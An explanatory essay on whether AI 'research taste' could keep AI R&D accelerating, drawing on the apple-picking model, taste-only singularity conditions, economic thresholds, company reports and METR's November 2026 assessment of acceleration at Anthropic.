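Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop the idea that a single number can describe research ability. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks apples quickly but can only reach up to a certain height, while people pick more slowly and can reach the top. In the equation below, λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x is the amount spent on agents (A) or humans (H), and r is how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of spending:

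share of apples left = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The two parts are the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose half the apples are low and agents pick five times as fast as people for the same money. The table shows the share of apples left on the tree.

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mixture |
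| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 68% | 82% | 68% |
| 0.65 | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 11% |

The agents start well ahead of people but soon run out of apples they can reach. In this example, a company should spend its first 0.28 units on agents, which pick three-quarters of the low apples, and the rest on people. Each new generation of agents reaches higher, so autonomous AI research would advance in jumps, with little progress in between. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to be smoother than this, because companies release new models often and human discoveries open up further work for agents.

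One article estimated in spring 2026 that agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week (or, elsewhere in the same article, a month). Running the agent a second time wouldn't double the improvement. In one case, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a training program for a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11%. Most were adjustments a person could have made.

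A public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible has produced both easy and deep improvements. Muon, an optimizer developed by people, cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements credited to AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by using faster library code and the other by merging two operations on the chip.

The model could explain what Jaffe and Sherburn found. An AI can use compute much more efficiently than experts and still finish with a similar score if it picks the same apples faster but reaches only a little higher. If so, a compute multiplier of 2.3 mostly measures speed among the low apples, and we can't extrapolate from it to predict deep discoveries. The AI Futures Model can't distinguish speed from reach because it summarizes all past progress as a single number for software efficiency. An agent's reach can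 still grow. The newest models in Jaffe and Sherburn's test began to modify the structure of known methods more often, though none invented a new method.

Iyer reads the apple-picking model as implying that AI lacks the taste for groundbreaking ideas, but the model can't be evidence for this because Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents can't reach the high apples. They define a low apple as one that an agent can pick. They also assume that both agents and people search at random, though they admit that in reality people can direct their attention. The model therefore leaves out much of what we mean by taste. It also leaves out the cost of running experiments.

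Their model doesn't imply a ceiling at the human level either. In its second version, agents grow taller by picking apples and can eventually reach higher than people. They keep improving without human help if β × f(λ) is greater than 1, where f(λ) is how densely apples grow at the agents' current height and β is how much height they gain per apple. Whether they keep improving past the human level therefore depends on how plentiful apples are above human reach. Nobody can count those apples before reaching them, so the model doesn't settle how far above people the agents could rise.

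### What the mathematics results show

The same article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a set of problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty, and some six hundred remained. Tao compared AI tools to machines that could jump two metres. He said they had cleared the lowest walls in a mountain range and might clear a few more when better models arrived, but they were "really bad at creating partial progress".

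AI's results on Erdős problems count against the view that AI can't find new approaches. Iyer, who doubts that AI can automate research, accepts that it has solved mathematical problems in innovative ways. But Erdős had already chosen the problems, so the results don't show whether AI can tell which problems are worth solving.

Most of the solved problems were probably easy ones, since Tao says AI worked through a long list and solved the easiest. But he was describing the models of spring 2026, so his comparison doesn't rule out later models solving harder problems.

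The results are weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof with little compute. A system that has one good idea in a thousand can write out all thousand and discard the failures, using little compute beyond its own thinking. By Lin and colleagues' figures, a real test of one proposed training change cost about $625, so testing a thousand would cost $625,000. That was for small models, where the results are noisy and may not hold at full size. An AI with excellent ideas but mediocre judgement about which of them will work can therefore succeed in mathematics, but in AI research it would have to spend compute testing the ideas that fail.

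Some AI research is like mathematics in that results can be checked quickly. For example, an agent can test almost at once whether new code does the same calculation faster. Google's AlphaEvolve used this kind of search to speed up one important piece of the code for training Gemini models by 23%. We should expect AI to surpass people by the most in work like this. A new design that helps only in very large models is much slower to test, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will soon be far better than people at finding such designs.

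### What would favour each side

Expert opinion is divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews came before most of the results described here.

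Measurements would be more useful. The compute multiplier in Jaffe and Sherburn's test was 2.3 in October 2026 and had been doubling every three months. At that rate, it would reach about 37 by October 2027. A figure near that, with final scores also moving well away from the experts', would favour large headroom. If the multiplier stayed below about 5 while AI systems kept improving at other things, that would favour the sceptics. Another test would be to give human experts ten times as much compute as the AI. If they still lost, this would show that the AI's advantage was more than tenfold without extrapolating from the human range.

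A company could test Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model by letting one AI do research for several months without upgrading it or letting people choose its directions. Their model predicts a burst of progress and then very little. If the AI instead kept finding improvements as large as Muon that also worked in much larger models, it would be reaching the high apples.

Researchers could test whether taste goes out of date by withholding a year of new results from an AI and then having it work on current problems. If it did nearly as well as an up-to-date copy, its taste would be mostly general, and fast progress wouldn't make that taste outdated. If it did much worse, even a very capable AI would have to keep using compute on experiments just to maintain its judgement.

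## Could improving taste alone make AI progress keep accelerating?

AI taste could rise far above the human range without making progress accelerate, because ideas also get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easier improvements first, so each further one takes more research. In the AI Futures Model, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI capability comes sooner than the last, even without more chips or faster coding. Its creators call this a taste-only singularity, and it usually drives the fastest takeoffs in their simulations.

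### The condition

Let S be software efficiency and R be research effort. The model can be written as

dS/dt = S^(1 − b) × R

so software efficiency grows at a proportional rate of R / S^b. The number b says how fast ideas get harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the b in the earlier formula for AI taste.) At b = 0.5, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate. At b = 1, it needs twice as much.

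Research effort is taste times experiment throughput. With compute and coding labour fixed, throughput stays constant and only taste can change. Suppose taste grows as S^m, so that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m. Research effort then grows as S^m too, and

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − b)

Progress therefore accelerates only if m is greater than b. At m − b = 0.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. At m − b = −0.2, each takes 15% more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

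| m − b | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29% less | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0.2 | 13% less | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 15% more | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement. At m − b = 0.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, which is why it is called a "singularity". In practice, the limits on taste would end the acceleration before that. The table also shows that a singularity driven by taste alone can be fairly slow. Even if m were below b, a real company's progress could speed up for a while because it keeps buying chips.

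### From 51% to 88%

Nobody knows m or b precisely, so the forecasters run thousands of simulations with different values. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of simulations with the settings Lifland chose in December 2025, and in 51% with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026.

In Lifland's simulations, AI went from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year 26% of the time and within three years 43% of the time. Lifland's own forecast was higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. That automation could speed up progress even where improving taste alone doesn't.

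Jaffe and Sherburn tested how their measurements would change the results of Kokotajlo's version. They related taste to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Kokotajlo's settings, AI taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using the faster rate in 10,000 simulations raised the share with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They describe these results as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

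A rough calculation shows why this number matters so much. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. If a doubling of software efficiency adds the same amount, m is 4.5/8, or about 0.56, in Kokotajlo's version and 4.5/4.6, or about 0.98, with TasteVal's trend.

We can estimate b from past growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency tripled each year, while the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute also roughly tripled. The AI Futures Model discounts people and experiments that work in parallel, so tripling both raises throughput by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.0. If growth was steady, b must be between 0.5 and 0.65. At the midpoint of about 0.58, Kokotajlo's m is almost exactly on the borderline, which fits a result of 51%. TasteVal's m is well above the borderline, and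 each doubling would take about 24% less time than the last.

Without the discount for parallel work, b would be 1 and even TasteVal's m would fall just short. The discount matters because it means past progress took less research effort than the growth in people and chips suggests, so new ideas have been getting harder to find at a slower rate.

### The assumptions behind the 88%

The substitution depends on four main assumptions:

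1. The trend since December 2025 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
2. The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the parts it does.
3. For each ECI point, taste improves as fast in a leading company's research as it does on small, quickly scored tasks.
4. The rest of the AI Futures Model is right, with Kokotajlo's settings.

The second is the weakest because there is already some evidence against it. Scores for judging research proposals showed no clear trend during the months when efficiency at experiments rose quickly. Suppose overall taste is the geometric average of experimental taste and problem choice, and problem choice doesn't improve at all. Then m halves to 0.49, which is below 0.58, and each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. For progress to keep accelerating, experimental taste would need a weight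 of at least about 60% in that average.

The first assumption depends on ten months of data. The 95% interval for the number of ECI points needed to double the compute multiplier is 3.1 to 8.8, and the upper end is slightly above the 8 points Kokotajlo had already assumed. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points.

The 88% also depends on treating a saving in experiment compute as an equal gain in research effort. If we instead count TasteVal's gains as extra compute in the formula for throughput, m falls from 0.98 to 0.64 when coding labour is abundant, and to 0.32 when coding and compute matter equally. Progress would barely accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the formula's discount applies to experiments run in parallel, while TasteVal measures time saved on a single chip.

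### A second route, through economics

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar condition without using the AI Futures Model. They ask whether better AI would raise research effort enough to keep accelerating AI progress if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three responses:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

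The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. It is estimated at 1, since both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 ECI points. For progress to keep accelerating, each added point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 0.154, in logarithmic terms, which is roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if the switch made its research about 15% more productive.

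Their estimate of the actual response is 0.09. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup, which is 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Meeting the threshold would have required about a twelvefold speedup over those 16 points.

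So by this calculation AI progress wasn't yet accelerating by itself, but the answer depends heavily on the estimate of past software progress. The next table shows the results for several of the estimates they list, with their other values unchanged.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Threshold per ECI point | Is 0.09 enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 0.18 | No |
| 3 times (their choice) | 0.15 | No |
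| 3.5 times | 0.13 | No |
| 10 times | 0.07 | Yes |

Two of the nine economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the response to keep rising as AI improves, so 0.09 may already be out of date.

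### What taste adds, and why automation matters

In the economists' model, better AI helps research only by making AI thinking more productive. The economists leave taste to future work. METR's February 2026 forecasting model also leaves out taste, so TasteVal's trend can't change its forecast.

Jaffe and Sherburn add taste as a second effect. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points, each point makes experiment compute more productive by ln 2/4.6, or 0.151. The condition then becomes

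γ × (share of spending on AI thinking) + 0.151 × (share on experiments that AI directs) > 0.154

Here γ measures how much more useful AI thinking becomes with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. At γ = 0.25, one more point makes the same amount of AI thinking about 28% more useful. The table uses that value and assumes that AI directs every experiment.

| People | AI thinking | Experiments | Total without taste | Total with taste |
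| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.025 | 0.161 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.151 |
| One-third | One-third | One-third | 0.083 | 0.134 |

In the first two rows, adding taste raises the total above the threshold of 0.154. Jaffe and Sherburn find that in a fully automated company this happens for almost any division of spending if γ is above about 0.21.

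The third row isolates taste by assuming that a company spends everything on experiments and nothing on AI thinking, which no company could do. On this route, the total is 0.003 too low for taste to sustain the acceleration by itself, but that shortfall is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

Full automation matters because the model weights each input by its share of spending. In the model, a better AI makes AI thinking and AI-directed experiments more productive, but not people's work. If a third of spending goes to people, only the upper half of the range for γ is high enough to keep progress accelerating. Once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, no value in the range is high enough. One estimate from 2024 put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training leading models, so better taste alone probably wouldn't keep progress accelerating at a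 company with a budget like that.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) implies that AI progress could keep accelerating at a company that still has some human researchers, but only if AI took over their remaining tasks fast enough. In the paper's model, research capacity rises with technology at the slower of two rates: the growth of effective compute, and the speed at which people stop being a bottleneck as the share of tasks only they can do shrinks. Progress accelerates if the slower rate, after a correction for duplicated work, exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

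Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ doesn't already include taste. That seems doubtful, since better judgement is presumably one reason a more capable model does more useful thinking. If γ does include taste, their calculation counts part of the benefit twice. The estimates of γ also combine two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

A company that meets the condition may later stop meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI can improve only one, even unlimited progress on it would just double overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most with algorithms that researchers can test using little compute, which is also the kind of work in TasteVal.

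### What companies report about research speed

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as these measures did. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

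The programmer Willison (2026) describes a chart in OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily use of agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. A Korean summary of the report, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), puts the agents' labour at 3.1 times that of people.

Anthropic published its own measurements the same month. Jaffe and Sherburn cite both companies' reports to support the claim that agents are automating a large amount of AI research. Lifland and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic graph showing how the share of the company's research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time.

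None of these figures isolates taste. A company can run more experiments because it writes code faster or has more chips, without choosing them any better. In the AI Futures Model, that would raise throughput and leave taste unchanged. A person may also have chosen the task that an AI carries out. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and an internal version of ECI. The ECI score measures the models that the research produces, so it combines the effects of taste, coding and compute.

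TasteVal isolates experimental taste, but not in the companies' own research. Anthropic's comparison of next steps in real research sessions also tested judgement directly, but it did not measure how much faster the research went as a result.

Forecasters disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a staff speedup about ten times larger than the one it had observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an AI safety researcher guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough. If the observed speedup was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that about a fortyfold speedup is needed, which is eight times the researcher's guess.

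### The update of November 2026

In early November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the findings. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

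METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, though the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

This was the estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. By their reckoning, AI's effect on progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They used several methods:

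| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's levels of task automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speedup from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

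The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods share evidence or assumptions. The last method gives a later date if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because progress in those simulations accelerates less sharply afterwards.

The first method extends taste, but nobody measured taste at Anthropic for it. Lifland and colleagues used the AI Futures Model to estimate taste from the pace of progress. The simulations in the last row also involve inferring good taste from fast progress, because those that match the 1.7-fold speedup tend to be ones in which AI already has good taste. If something else caused the speedup, the inference fails.

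In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's conclusion was about training compute, and argues that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If AI were responsible for half of the extra speed instead of 80%, its contribution would fall from 1.7 to 1.45 times the earlier pace.

Even a correct figure of 1.7 wouldn't show whether m is greater than b. The condition concerns how growth changes as software improves while compute and coding stay fixed, but both changed at Anthropic. Coding agents could have produced the whole speedup with no improvement in taste. Taste could also have improved a lot without keeping up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

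Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. METR studied only automated AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies don't have. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can keep accelerating while the broad ones do not.
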